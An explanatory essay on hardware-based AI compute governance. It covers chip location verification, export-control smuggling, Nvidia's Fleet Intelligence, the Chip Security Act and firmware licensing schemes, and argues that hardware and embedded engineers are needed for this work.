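# AI Alignment and Governance Problems That Need Embedded Systems and Hardware Engineers

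## The hardware behind AI and the engineers who build it

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems do what their developers and users intend. AI governance is the laws, agreements and company rules under which people build and use those systems. Most work in both fields concerns software, training data or policy, but some proposals depend on equipment, such as chips that report their location, sealed boxes around processors, probes on network cables, and switches that stop a running model. Before a regulator can rely on such a device, somebody has to design it, manufacture it and test it against attacks in a laboratory. That work falls to hardware engineers, who design circuits and machines, and to embedded systems engineers, who program the small computers inside other equipment, such as the controller of a car's brakes.

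Few of these engineers have worked on AI governance so far. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) found that policy researchers, legal scholars and political scientists had written almost all of the governance literature on hardware mechanisms, without assessing whether the mechanisms could be built, what they would cost or which attackers they could withstand. Engineers who publish on hardware security rarely write about governance.

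### From the chip to the building

Developers train and run large AI models in data centers, buildings that hold thousands of linked computers. The lowest layer of this hardware is the AI chip, a processor for the arithmetic of AI models. It is usually a GPU (graphics processing unit), a type of chip first made for drawing images. Nvidia's H100, the standard example in much of the governance literature, has 80 billion transistors. Chip designers describe the circuit in a specialized programming language, verification engineers simulate it to find mistakes, and a factory then prints it in silicon. Nobody can change the circuit after that, so new functions arrive slowly. In *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimated that leading firms would need 18 months to four years to build adequate governance functions into AI chips.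 Ansari cites a further four years for enough of those chips to come into use.

Stacks of high-bandwidth memory sit in the same package as the processor. They hold the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and feed them to the processor. Packaging engineers join these parts and keep the connections fast and cool. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) lists existing proposals, including one to add a small chip to the package to monitor memory traffic.

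The package sits on a circuit board, next to sensors and the regulators that supply it with a low voltage and a very large current. Board designers lay out the copper connections. Mechanical and thermal engineers design the case, the heat sinks and the pipes for liquid coolant. Designing a sealed enclosure for an AI chip is also largely their job, because heat and cables must still pass through it.

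An AI server contains several AI chips and ordinary processors. Most data center servers also contain a baseboard management controller, a separate small computer that keeps running while the main machine is off. It reads the sensors, switches the power and installs updates, so technicians can manage thousands of servers remotely. The controller, GPU, network card and power supply all run firmware, the low-level software stored on each device to start and control its hardware. Firmware engineers write and maintain this software. Because firmware, unlike silicon, can be changed after the hardware is sold, it is the quickest place to add a governance function and also an obvious place to remove one.

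Training a large model uses thousands of chips at once, and the chips exchange intermediate results throughout. Short electrical links connect the chips inside a server, and switches and optical fiber connect the servers. Network engineers plan the network's layout, and specialists in optics and high-speed electronics build the equipment. Network taps, which copy or fingerprint the data passing along a cable, require both kinds of expertise.

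The last layer is the building and its power supply. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry et al., 2024) reports that a large Microsoft data center in Iowa, of the type that trained OpenAI's GPT-4, probably had a capacity above 100 megawatts. It cites an estimate that only about 140 data centers of that class existed in 2023. Power engineers design the transformers, distribution systems and backup supply. Instrumentation engineers choose and calibrate the meters. Control engineers build the automatic systems that keep temperature and load within limits and disconnect equipment when a reading is abnormal. The same skill applies to emergency stops for AI systems.

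### Terms from AI and device security

Training adjusts a model's weights, and inference runs the finished model to produce outputs. A phone that groups photographs by face performs inference with a model the manufacturer trained earlier on other machines. Developers train large language models in two stages. They first pretrain a model on text, then use reinforcement learning to teach it, among other things, to solve science problems, write code and act as a helpful assistant (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). The same chips can do both training and inference, so a rule that limits only training needs a way to tell them apart.

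Engineers measure training compute in FLOP, or floating-point operations, such as multiplying two decimal numbers. FLOP measures the amount of work, while FLOP per second measures a chip's speed. The figure 10^25 FLOP appears repeatedly in AI law. A phone performing a trillion operations a second would need more than 300,000 years to do that much work. One H100 is roughly a thousand times faster and would still take about three centuries. Ten thousand H100s working at 40 percent of full speed would finish in a month, so training on this scale has required large clusters.

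A device's check on its own software is only as reliable as the code that performs it, and that code needs checking too. The chain of checks therefore has to start from a root of trust, a small piece of hardware and code whose correctness every later check depends on. Apple builds the first code that an iPhone runs into the chip at the factory, along with a key for checking what comes next. In a procedure called secure boot, this code checks the digital signature on the next program and starts it only if the signature is genuine. Each program then checks the next in the same way, up to the operating system. (A digital signature is a number that only the holder of a secret key can compute and that anyone with the matching public key can check.) The H100 has a comparable arrangement, with keys that Nvidia fuses into the chip during manufacture. It also supports attestation, in which a device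 signs a statement about its identity and the software it is running.

The word "tamper-proof", common in policy papers, blurs the distinction between three properties, all of which a shop's payment terminal can have. A seal that tears when someone lifts the cover makes the terminal tamper-evident, meaning it shows that somebody opened it. Hard resin over the circuits makes it tamper-resistant, meaning difficult to open. A fine mesh of wires around the part that stores the secret keys makes it tamper-responding, because breaking the mesh causes the terminal to erase the keys, which makes it useless to a thief.

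A prover makes a claim and a verifier checks it, and hardware can act for either one. When a customer pays by card, the chip on the card acts for the prover by computing a code from the payment details and a secret key. The bank's hardware security module, a hardened computer that stores the bank's keys and does not release them, acts for the verifier by checking the code. In AI governance, the prover is a developer or state claiming, for instance, that a training run stayed under some limit, and the verifier is a regulator or another state. The prover usually wants to reveal nothing beyond the claim, since its weights and code are valuable secrets.

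### Why compute looks governable

The main ingredients of an AI model include computing power ("compute"), data, algorithms and skilled people. Sastry and colleagues argue that compute is the easiest of these to govern because it can be detected, withheld and measured.

Compute is detectable because large-scale training has needed thousands of specialized chips in buildings up to several football fields in size, with permits, cooling plants and power lines that outsiders can see. It is excludable because whoever holds a chip can refuse it to others, and because capacity in use by one person is unavailable to others. Data and algorithms are harder to restrict because anyone can easily copy them once they are published. The US government tried to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s and failed. Compute is also quantifiable because an inspector can count chips and look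 up their speed, memory and communication bandwidth in a specification.

Sastry and colleagues add a fourth property, a concentrated supply chain. One company, TSMC of Taiwan, makes the large majority of the most advanced AI chips. TSMC depends on lithography machines that only ASML of the Netherlands produces, and Nvidia had over 90 percent of the market for data center GPU designs at the time of their paper. A rule that binds a few firms can therefore cover nearly every advanced chip in the world, as long as the supply chain stays concentrated.

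The case has weak points, several of which its own proponents acknowledge. A state could put a data center underground or inside another industrial plant, although Sastry and colleagues knew of no AI supercomputer hidden this way. Even when inspectors find a data center, they may not know what it is running, and most data centers mix AI with other work. More fundamentally, the compute needed to train a capable model keeps falling. On December 4, 2026, Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, disclosed that most of the Claude models it released that year had taken less than 10^26 FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). McCandlish credited better algorithms for much of the recent progress. Training that needs less compute can be done in smaller facilities, which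 are harder to find. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) concludes that at lower compute thresholds, preventing chips from leaving a control regime stays tractable, but detecting hidden capacity becomes intractable. Training methods that need little communication between chips also make detection harder. Ansari reports that startups have already trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents at ordinary internet speeds, though it is not yet known how far such methods can keep up with the largest runs.

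Compute thresholds are nevertheless already in law. Under the European Union's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP, and its provider must then evaluate the model, assess its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that a model will meet it, and may argue at the same time that the model poses no such risk. The notification must include the provider's own estimate of the compute and the method of calculation, as the trade publication PPC Land notes in *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*.

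The Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines since August 2, 2026. Its AI Office sent model providers a first round of formal information requests on August 24, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer who represents such providers. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff that summer, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). Officials can demand documents and punish false ones, but they have no way to measure compute themselves. Compute is easy to measure in principle, but so far only the regulated companies measure it. Ansari found the same gap in the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom: none had an independent technical means of confirming that a reported figure was accurate or that a developer had disclosed every relevant run.

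### A careless firm, a smuggler and a state

Whether a device is good enough depends on who wants to defeat it. CNAS distinguishes minimally, covertly and openly adversarial settings, and Ansari sorts adversaries into commercial actors, well-resourced groups outside government, and states. An "adversary" here is anyone who tries to get around a mechanism, including an otherwise respectable company evading a rule.

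A careless firm undercounts its compute, skips an update or disables a monitoring program that slows its work. It can also be located, has auditors and could lose its business. Signed firmware and secure boot can in principle handle most of what such a firm would try, and the best AI chips already have both in some form.

CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024) describes a reported case in which a smuggler used a Malaysian shell company to buy 2,400 AI chips through a reseller. The chips first went into a local data center to deceive inspectors, and then to China. A single inspection can catch an honest mistake but not a scheme like this. A smuggler's customer also has physical access to the chip. The H100's security features come from cloud computing, where the worry is one customer spying on another, and according to a RAND report that Ansari quotes, they "do not protect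 the operation of the GPU itself from physical attack". Ansari adds that commercially available tools already let a well-funded group try to extract secrets by measuring a chip's power use or electromagnetic emissions.

States have laboratories that can open a chip and alter its circuits, but Ansari thinks this is a limited threat because each chip must be altered individually, and nobody could plausibly do that to thousands. The more serious threat is that a state's agents insert a hidden flaw during design, packaging or manufacture, so that every chip in a production run carries it. For states, Ansari proposes a standard of tamper evidence, modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors look for signs that a country has diverted nuclear material. That standard works only where inspectors can visit, so it can suit a treaty between states and still fail against a smuggler,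 who is a much weaker opponent. Nobody will see a torn seal on a smuggled chip, so the chip has to respond to tampering by itself.

Everyday devices are also an imperfect guide because their security has a different purpose. A phone's security serves its owner, whereas a governance function on an AI chip serves an outsider and constrains the chip's owner, who can take the chip apart. CNAS warns that commercial versions of these technologies do not typically withstand a well-resourced attacker with physical access. Owners also have reason to be suspicious of such functions. CNAS gives the US National Security Agency's Clipper chip as the example to avoid, because it was supposed to improve security but contained a back door through which officials could read private data. Rival states are unlikely to trust processors made by the other side, which is one reason some designs, including the one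 in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O*, put the monitoring equipment on the network instead of on the chip.

### Hardware questions and machine-learning questions

Some AI safety problems require devices that someone must build and test, some require knowledge of machine learning, and some require both. Checking that a chip is in the country named on its export license depends on signals, clocks and keys, so an expert on language models has little to add. Finding out whether a model that took 10^25 FLOP to train could help someone break into a hospital's network requires studying the model, and measuring its power supply won't help. Identifying a training run takes both kinds of expertise. A power meter can record that a cluster drew a steady load for six weeks, but someone who knows how training runs behave has to judge whether it was a training run.

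## Checking where exported AI chips are

Since 2022 the United States has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China and several other countries. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers these controls, can refuse to license a shipment, but it has no reliable way to find out where a chip is once it is installed. BIS would get one from location verification, which means any check that an exported chip is in the place, or at least the country, where it is supposed to be. The idea started in research papers, but Nvidia now has a tool for it, and Congress is considering a bill that would require some form of checking.

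### How restricted chips reach China

An AI chip rarely goes straight from its designer to its user. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes the usual route in *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026). A factory outside the United States makes the chip, which may then pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller. Someone could divert it at each sale, and most sales happen where American police have no authority.

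*Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026), a report for the research nonprofit C4ADS, uses Chinese government records, Southeast Asian trade data and company registers to trace three ways restricted Nvidia chips probably reach Chinese users. It covers purchases by universities, transshipment through Southeast Asia, and the ownership structure behind a company that imported $4.6 billion of chips and was already under US scrutiny.

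Nobody knows how many AI chips have been smuggled into China. Indictments and press investigations have exposed more than ten smuggling schemes, and the chips in those cases set a minimum. Tavenner cites an estimate of over 450,000 advanced AI chips smuggled in 2024 and 2025, enough for one or two of the largest AI supercomputers of early 2026. Such estimates depend heavily on a guess about how much smuggling goes undetected. The true total is twice what investigators have found if half goes undetected, and ten times as large if nine-tenths does.

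BIS currently relies on trade and licensing data, intelligence reports, industry tips, self-reporting by companies, and visits to customers abroad. US authorities have also hidden tracking devices in some shipments they thought likely to be diverted, according to a Reuters report quoted in Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025). These devices track the box or server they were placed in, but a check that uses the chip's own identity could still work after the chip has left its packaging and changed owners.

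### How a timed reply limits the distance

Most proposals favor ping-based location verification, also called delay-based verification. It needs a trusted server at a known place, called a landmark, and a chip that holds a secret key.

The landmark sends the chip a challenge, such as a new random number. The chip signs the challenge with its key and sends the result back. The landmark then checks the signature, which shows that this particular chip produced the reply. Because the challenge is new each time, nobody can prepare the reply in advance. The landmark also measures the round-trip time on its own clock, so the measurement doesn't depend on the chip's clock.

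No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 km in a millisecond (ms). The chip's maximum distance is therefore half the round-trip time multiplied by the speed of light. A round trip of 1 ms means the chip is at most 150 km away, and a round trip of 20 ms means it is at most 3,000 km away.

Suppose a chip is licensed to be in Malaysia, and the landmark is in Kuala Lumpur. The nearest Chinese province is the island of Hainan, about 1,900 km away, and even light would need nearly 13 ms to get there and back. A chip that responds within 12 ms therefore can't be in Hainan or mainland China. A data center in Johor, at the southern end of the Malay Peninsula, is only about 300 km from the landmark and could respond over a direct fiber in about 3 ms, so an honest owner there would pass easily. But if the response takes 20 ms, the circle of possible locations includes the Chinese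 city of Guangzhou as well as all of Malaysia, so the test can't rule out that the chip is in China.

Real networks are slower than light in a vacuum because light in glass fiber covers only about 200 km per millisecond, cables take detours, and every switch adds a delay. A reply that arrives over fiber within 1 ms comes from at most 100 km away, and usually from much closer. A verifier could use the fiber speed to draw a smaller circle, but this assumes that nobody has a faster link, and radio signals travel through air at almost the full speed of light. If the chip takes 5 ms to compute a signature, the circle's radius grows by 750 km unless the verifier knows the computing time and can safely subtract it.

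How much this matters depends on how close the landmark is to the country it needs to rule out. Hanoi is only about 130 km from the Chinese border, so a landmark there could rule out China only for a chip that replied in less than 0.9 ms. With a limit that short, a slow signature or a badly routed cable would make a chip fail the check even if it was outside China.

The delay in a chip's reply sets an upper limit on how far away the chip could be. The owner can make the chip look farther away by slowing the reply, but can't make it look closer than it is, because the reply can't travel faster than light. Grunewald, a researcher who studies chip smuggling, says in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* that with a prompt reply, officials "can rule out that the chip is further away". This suits export control, where the owner wants to show that the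 chip is close to a permitted place. A slow reply isn't evidence of smuggling, since network congestion can also delay it.

Using several landmarks around a chip narrows down its location further, because the chip must lie where all their circles overlap. Software can also estimate a likely position, rather than a strict limit, from how delay usually relates to distance on the internet. *Location Verification for AI Chips* (2024), from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), gives a precision of roughly 10 to 1,000 km for such methods. *BFT-PoLoc* (2024) describes a working service that located internet addresses to within 100 km over a large part of the area it covered. The service was not built for AI chips, but it was designed for a similar problem, in which some participants are assumed to report false distances.

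An estimate of a chip's location is easier to distort than the limit that the speed of light sets on its distance. Earlier research on internet geolocation showed that people can shift an estimated position by raising the measured delays and, in some systems, by lowering them. IAPS gives the example of a private fiber line without the usual congestion. Replies arrive sooner than they would over an ordinary connection, so the chip is estimated to be closer than it is, although the light-speed limit still holds. IAPS concluded that moderately and highly capable adversaries could still manipulate delay-based methods, but thought the checks would discourage most people from trying.

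The scheme also works only if a key cannot leave its chip. The timing limits the distance to whatever device holds the key, and the verifier infers that this device is the chip.

### Why satellite positioning does not suit AI chips

GPS is far more precise, with typical errors of about 3 to 100 m. But a GPS receiver works out its own position from radio signals and then reports the result, so the verifier has to trust both the signals and the report. A smuggler has a strong motive to fake either one, and controls the room the chip is in. IAPS found that equipment costing about $200 could fake GPS signals. The signals are also often too weak to penetrate the walls of a data center, according to AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*

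A phone can also find its position from nearby cell towers and Wi-Fi routers, usually to within 50 to 500 m in a city. An AI chip would need at least an extra antenna to do the same. IAPS judged the underlying systems too insecure for an owner with a real incentive to cheat. Either method might be good enough for a closely supervised company that fears getting caught.

An expert quoted in Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* describes a more local check, in which systems constantly check that their neighbors are still present. Moving one machine unnoticed would require moving the whole group, though the check doesn't reveal where the group is. The article adds that no single approach works best everywhere, because chips and systems differ in how precisely they need to be located and in how much power, performance and money can be spared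 for it.

### What CSET recommends

The most detailed assessment so far is CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, which Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen published in September 2026. They compared physical inspections, inspections by mail and video, inventory management tools, and geolocation by satellite, network surroundings and ping. They judged each method on verifiability, accuracy, security and repeatability. Roughly, a regulator must be able to confirm the result, the result must be precise enough to use, a dishonest owner must not be able to fake it, and the check must work again next month.

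Only pings and physical inspections met all four. The other methods fell short on security, and some on verifiability or accuracy too.

The researchers simulated more than 10 million scenarios and calculated, for each, what each method would cost and how many diverted chips it could be expected to detect. Feldgoise told Tavenner that inspections did not detect more diverted chips per dollar than pings in any scenario. The advantage of pings grows as companies install more chips, because one landmark can serve a great many chips, while an inspector has to travel to each site. The simulation compares the two methods only under assumed conditions. It can't predict how many smuggled chips a real system would find, because that depends on how smugglers respond.

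CSET describes the overall cost as "feasible but non-trivial". IAPS was more optimistic two years earlier. It thought a software-only scheme would probably cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years, and that chip companies should try it first on the chips most at risk of diversion. That estimate is now mainly of historical interest, because CSET's recommended system involves much more than software on a chip and a set of landmarks. It also includes a certified operator, reporting servers, a record of where each chip belongs and inspectors to follow up the results.

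CSET proposes that each responsible company first choose its own method instead of having to use this system immediately, so that industry can develop and test several. After a trial period, BIS could require whichever method worked best or continue to let companies choose.

Two features of the proposed design deal with dishonesty, or at least conflicts of interest. First, a single body, which could be BIS, the chip designers or trusted third parties, would know where every chip is supposed to be and be responsible for reporting any chip found elsewhere, however often it had changed hands. Second, a third party certified by BIS would run the landmarks and reporting servers, so that companies would not be checking their own sales. An earlier CNAS report on smuggling (2025) suggested that BIS could keep such a record of intended locations current by requiring notice whenever anyone exports,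 re-exports or transfers a controlled chip.

A register of AI chips and their owners is as important as the location measurement. Mobile networks use a similar record. Every phone has a unique number, and a network can refuse a phone whose number is on a register of stolen devices. A register of AI chips would also let a regulator notice which chips are not reporting. IAPS lists chips that never report, or that stop reporting, among those a regulator should look into. A smuggled chip that stays off the internet won't answer a challenge, but investigators can look up its last known owner. A missing report is weak evidence by itself, since chips also fail, go into storage or run on networks that their owners keep isolated for good reasons, which is one reason CSET wants inspectors to follow up the leads.

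Still, CSET concludes that while location verification would generate leads and make smuggling more expensive, its "significant shortcomings" limit its value and have had too little attention. One shortcoming is that pings are imprecise. CSET puts their best accuracy at about 20 miles, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds* (2026), so a chip could move from an approved data center to an unapproved one across town without any visible change in its position.

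Pings also can't show who is using a chip. *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, published by Tech Policy Press in May 2025, gives the example of a GPU in a Singapore server. The chip might be running cloud services for an American company or belong to a training cluster controlled by an intermediary with ties to China, and its location would be the same in both cases. The article also called real-time tracking infeasible at scale. That claim is weaker against the current proposals, which need only occasional country-level checks. The objection about users still applies, because a chip could pass a location check while someone in another country uses it over the internet. Opening a Senate hearing in December 2026, Senator Tim Scott said that Chinese developers reportedly use advanced American chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand this way (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of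 Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence in December 2025 and made it generally available for free in May 2026. It began as a product for running data centers. According to *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026), Nvidia offered it to customers as a way to see all their GPUs worldwide in one view, monitor the machines' health, and verify the GPUs' integrity cryptographically. The software is open source.

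On November 30, 2026, Nvidia said that it would require "neoclouds" outside the United States, companies whose business is renting out GPUs, to use Fleet Intelligence. This gave the tool a second purpose, which is to let these companies verify the identity and location of their products when BIS audits them. The tool covered more than 100,000 data center GPUs at the time. Nvidia also said that its staff would continue to visit customers after delivery to check that the products were still where they should be. *Nvidia adds GPU tracking and a compliance chief before Huang faces Congress* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Bloomberg described the new policies as a shift from Nvidia's earlier opposition to tighter controls.

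The requirement's effect is hard to judge. Voltgrid News notes that Nvidia has not said when it takes effect, which chip models it covers or what happens to a company that refuses. Nvidia also hasn't said how many GPUs it has in the field, so outsiders can't tell what share 100,000 represents. That number is less than a quarter of the GPUs that may have been smuggled into China in two years, if the estimate of 450,000 is roughly right. The tool relies on attestation, which Nvidia reportedly supports only on its Blackwell and Vera Rubin GPUs, and this would leave out the older H100.

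The design also differs from CSET's in that the cloud company runs the tool and produces the location records for an audit. CSET wants a certified outsider to run the servers and a single body to watch every chip. The requirement will be most useful with neoclouds that want to stay on good terms with Nvidia. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at a server company with a hub in Malaysia, told Martin that his firm would gladly promise to adopt the tool if that helped customers get approval for GPUs. A shell company that plans to ship its chips on to China has no such reason to cooperate, and the requirement as announced doesn't cover universities or resellers.

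No outside test of the tool's accuracy has appeared. Nvidia confirmed to Reuters that the tool could indicate which country chips were in but would not say whether it could prevent smuggling, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), citing a report in MIT Technology Review. The tool's effect on smuggling would be hard to measure, because any drop in missing chips might instead be due to the licenses that BIS began requiring in November 2026 for advanced chips going to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil.

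### The Chip Security Act

Republican Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 with bipartisan support. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, the original text would require high-performance AI chips to have "chip security mechanisms" before export, and would require exporters to report credible evidence that a chip had been diverted or tampered with.

The revised Chip Security Act, which the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved in March 2026, would allow mechanisms other than pings. Under the text quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a mechanism may consist of software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure, and "periodic on-site audits or inventories" are one of about four options. The Commerce Department would choose among the options. Within a year of the law's passage, it would have to require a mechanism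 that reliably shows whether a chip has gone to a forbidden destination, "to the maximum extent practicable" and with techniques feasible at the time.

Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, objects that the "periodic" inspections need not be unannounced, so an owner who knows the date can prepare the building before the inspectors arrive. In the Malaysian case that CNAS described, a smuggler did something similar, putting chips in a local data center just long enough to deceive inspectors. Nuclear inspectors avoid this problem by coming at random or at short notice. Rehman also thinks a year is too long, given how fast AI is advancing.

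Nvidia has campaigned under the slogan "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." The bill's supporters respond by citing one of its clauses, which CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* quotes from a version earlier than the committee's. Under that clause, nobody may read the law as requiring a mechanism that could hinder a chip's functionality, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". (Geofencing would make a chip stop working outside a permitted area.) The CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that backs the bill, says that it "explicitly forbids these mechanisms", but the quoted clause does not stop a manufacturer from installing one. The wider dispute over kill switches concerns a different device from a location check, which only reports where a chip is and leaves it working whatever the result.

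The bill's best chance of becoming law is as part of the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defense bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than 50 years. In November 2026, lawmakers were considering adding it and two other chip-security bills. Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signaled his support for a group of chip bills on December 3 (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reported the next day that his was the last approval needed to attach three export-control bills to the package. The main one is the AI Overwatch Act, which would block sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. Its sponsor, Senator Jim Banks, said soon afterwards that the package also included export-control legislation from Cotton (IANS, *Republican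 Senator says US must pass chip export-control law now*, 2026). Banks did not name the legislation, but it is most likely the Chip Security Act. Congress had not yet passed the defense bill.

### The dispute over feasibility

The Semiconductor Industry Association, of which Nvidia is a member, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman from Illinois and a cosponsor of the bill, told MIT Technology Review that when technical safeguards came up in private discussions, Nvidia's representatives responded, "yeah, of course we can do this". They never put it in writing, according to Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026), and Nvidia did not respond when MIT Technology Review asked about it.

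This is one politician's recollection of private conversations, and Foster wants the bill to pass. The association also has an interest, because its members would have to carry out the mandate. The technical evidence suggests that each side is partly right. The Heritage Foundation's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* reports that delay-based verification has already been demonstrated on Nvidia H100s, so existing chips can answer a timed challenge. That makes it hard to call the basic function "infeasible." "Untested" is fairer, because a demonstration with a cooperative owner doesn't show how the system would perform with hundreds of thousands of chips in dozens of countries, some of them held by people trying to deceive it.

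The objection also matters less because the committee's text does not commit to one technology. If pings worked badly, the Commerce Department could require audits instead. Newsroom America describes a ping when a GPU comes online as the toughest of the bill's options. CSET's trial period would also help, since it would produce the test results that both sides now lack.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, testified before the Senate Banking Committee on December 3, 2026. Senators asked about chips smuggled into China and about Nvidia's sales to Megaspeed, a Singapore company that the US government is investigating over smuggling. In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), Huang said that Nvidia had developed Fleet Intelligence to help detect and prevent smuggling. He added, "I have come to recognize that no company alone can stop smuggling", and promised to share information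 with the government. He also said that he had not believed Megaspeed was diverting chips to China, but that recent media reports had raised further questions and Nvidia would keep investigating.

The statement doesn't mention any smuggled chips found by Fleet Intelligence, and it takes no position on the Chip Security Act. But it presents location technology as something Nvidia has already deployed, which is hard to reconcile with the association's position in March. The Megaspeed affair illustrates why CSET wants someone other than the seller to do the checking. Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has said he did not suspect the customer, whose purchases are now under federal investigation.

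### The engineering work

A location check first needs firmware engineers to write the routine that receives a challenge and returns a signed reply. The routine has to take nearly the same time on every run, even when the chip is busy training a model, because each unexplained millisecond adds 150 km to the radius of the circle where the chip could be. It also has to run on chips that customers already own, so engineers have to deliver it as an update to machines in many countries without interrupting the machines' work or giving intruders a new way in.

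Storing the key is work for hardware security engineers, who need to test how long a key fused into a chip can withstand an owner with a laboratory and months to work, and how much the attack costs. Extracting keys is impractical for a smuggler with 2,000 chips if each one takes weeks of skilled work and the process ruins the chip. But if a single exploit exposes the keys in every chip of a given model, the location system fails for all of them.

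Network engineers have to decide where the landmarks go. IAPS says this is hard because the aim is to cover every relevant region with as few servers as possible, and the best placement changes as companies lay new cables and reroute traffic. Kuala Lumpur might need one landmark, while northern Vietnam might need several. Engineers would have to measure normal delays from each data center over weeks, learn how much they vary, and set a limit that catches a chip in the wrong country without raising an alarm whenever a cable breaks. They also have to protect the landmarks, because a false clock or position would spoil every measurement a landmark makes.

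Field inspectors deal with the cases that measurement can't settle. An inspector who arrives at a data center with a list of 500 serial numbers has to find the machines, confirm that the chips inside are the ones on the list, and notice if any servers are empty cases. Technicians who have worked in data centers already have much of the knowledge this takes, because they know how people build and wire them. IAPS has also published Avellar's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, a guide to checks that the government could introduce within about a year, selected for low cost and feasibility.

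## Licenses, usage meters and off switches inside the chip

Unlike a location check, offline licensing would make a smuggled chip stop working. Researchers at RAND and CNAS have proposed giving an AI chip an allowance of computation, which it would count down as it works. When the allowance ran out, the chip would halt until its owner loaded a new license signed by a regulator.

"Offline" means that the regulator needs no connection to the chip. The owner of an isolated data center can collect the chips' identity numbers, apply by email and load the licenses by hand. To turn a chip off, the regulator stops issuing licenses and lets the allowance run out. This works even if a smuggler keeps the chip in a shielded room without internet access, which would block an "off" command. Engineers call this a dead man's switch, after the handle that a train driver has to keep holding for the train to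 move. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes the same mechanism as a "pause button", because a treaty body could refuse renewals to everyone at once if AI development became too dangerous.

### A version in firmware

*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) describes the simplest form, which a manufacturer could deliver as a firmware update to chips it has already sold. Each license is a small file containing one chip's identity number, a serial number for the license and a permitted number of clock cycles. The paper's example allows 10^15 cycles. An H100 typically runs at 1.7 billion cycles a second, so it would use them up in about a week.

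When the chip starts, secure boot confirms that the firmware is genuine. The firmware then looks for a license in the chip's memory. It checks that the license is for this chip, that the license's serial number is higher than any the chip has used, that the allowance of cycles is a sensible number, and that the signature matches the regulator's public key. If all these checks pass, the chip records the serial number as used, adds the allowance to its meter and works normally. When the meter reaches zero, the chip halts and looks for the next license. Owners can store several licenses in advance to avoid interruptions, but the chip loses whatever remains of the current license when the power goes off.

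In RAND's gentler version, a chip whose license has expired would fall to 1 percent of its normal performance, according to Ansari. RAND compared this to Intel On Demand, a commercial product that unlocks processor features for customers who pay. There is therefore a precedent for selling chips with restricted performance or features, but Intel's product did not have to resist tampering by smugglers with access to a laboratory.

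The firmware version depends on two kinds of protected memory. One stores the lowest firmware version number the chip will accept, which can only go up, so that an owner cannot reinstall an older, genuine copy that has no meter. Petrie infers from Nvidia's product documents that the H100 has this protection. But if the manufacturer signs a release with a serious flaw, any chip that has not yet moved past that version can install it and stay on it indefinitely.

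The other memory records which licenses the chip has used. If it is ordinary flash memory, an owner can restore its earlier contents and reuse a license. Petrie suggests using spare eFuses instead, tiny links that a chip can burn once and never restore, but estimates that a chip may have only tens or hundreds of them. If each license burns one fuse, a chip with 100 spare fuses needs licenses that last about 18 days each to run for five years. With 30 fuses, each license has to last two months, so a stolen chip could keep running for up to two months after the regulator stopped licensing it. A chip without suitable memory could request new permission every time it starts, but this makes the system more complicated.

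A firmware update does not protect against someone who opens the machine and tampers with the meter's wiring. Petrie responds that such attacks may need expensive equipment and may be hard to repeat reliably on thousands of chips. That is plausible for a thief with a few servers, but nobody has tested it.

### Thousands of small locks

The later design is slower to deploy than a firmware update but offers much stronger protection. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes spreading thousands of "security blocks" across each new AI chip. Each block is a small independent circuit that handles a simple but essential part of the chip's ordinary work, such as adding numbers or routing data packets left or right.

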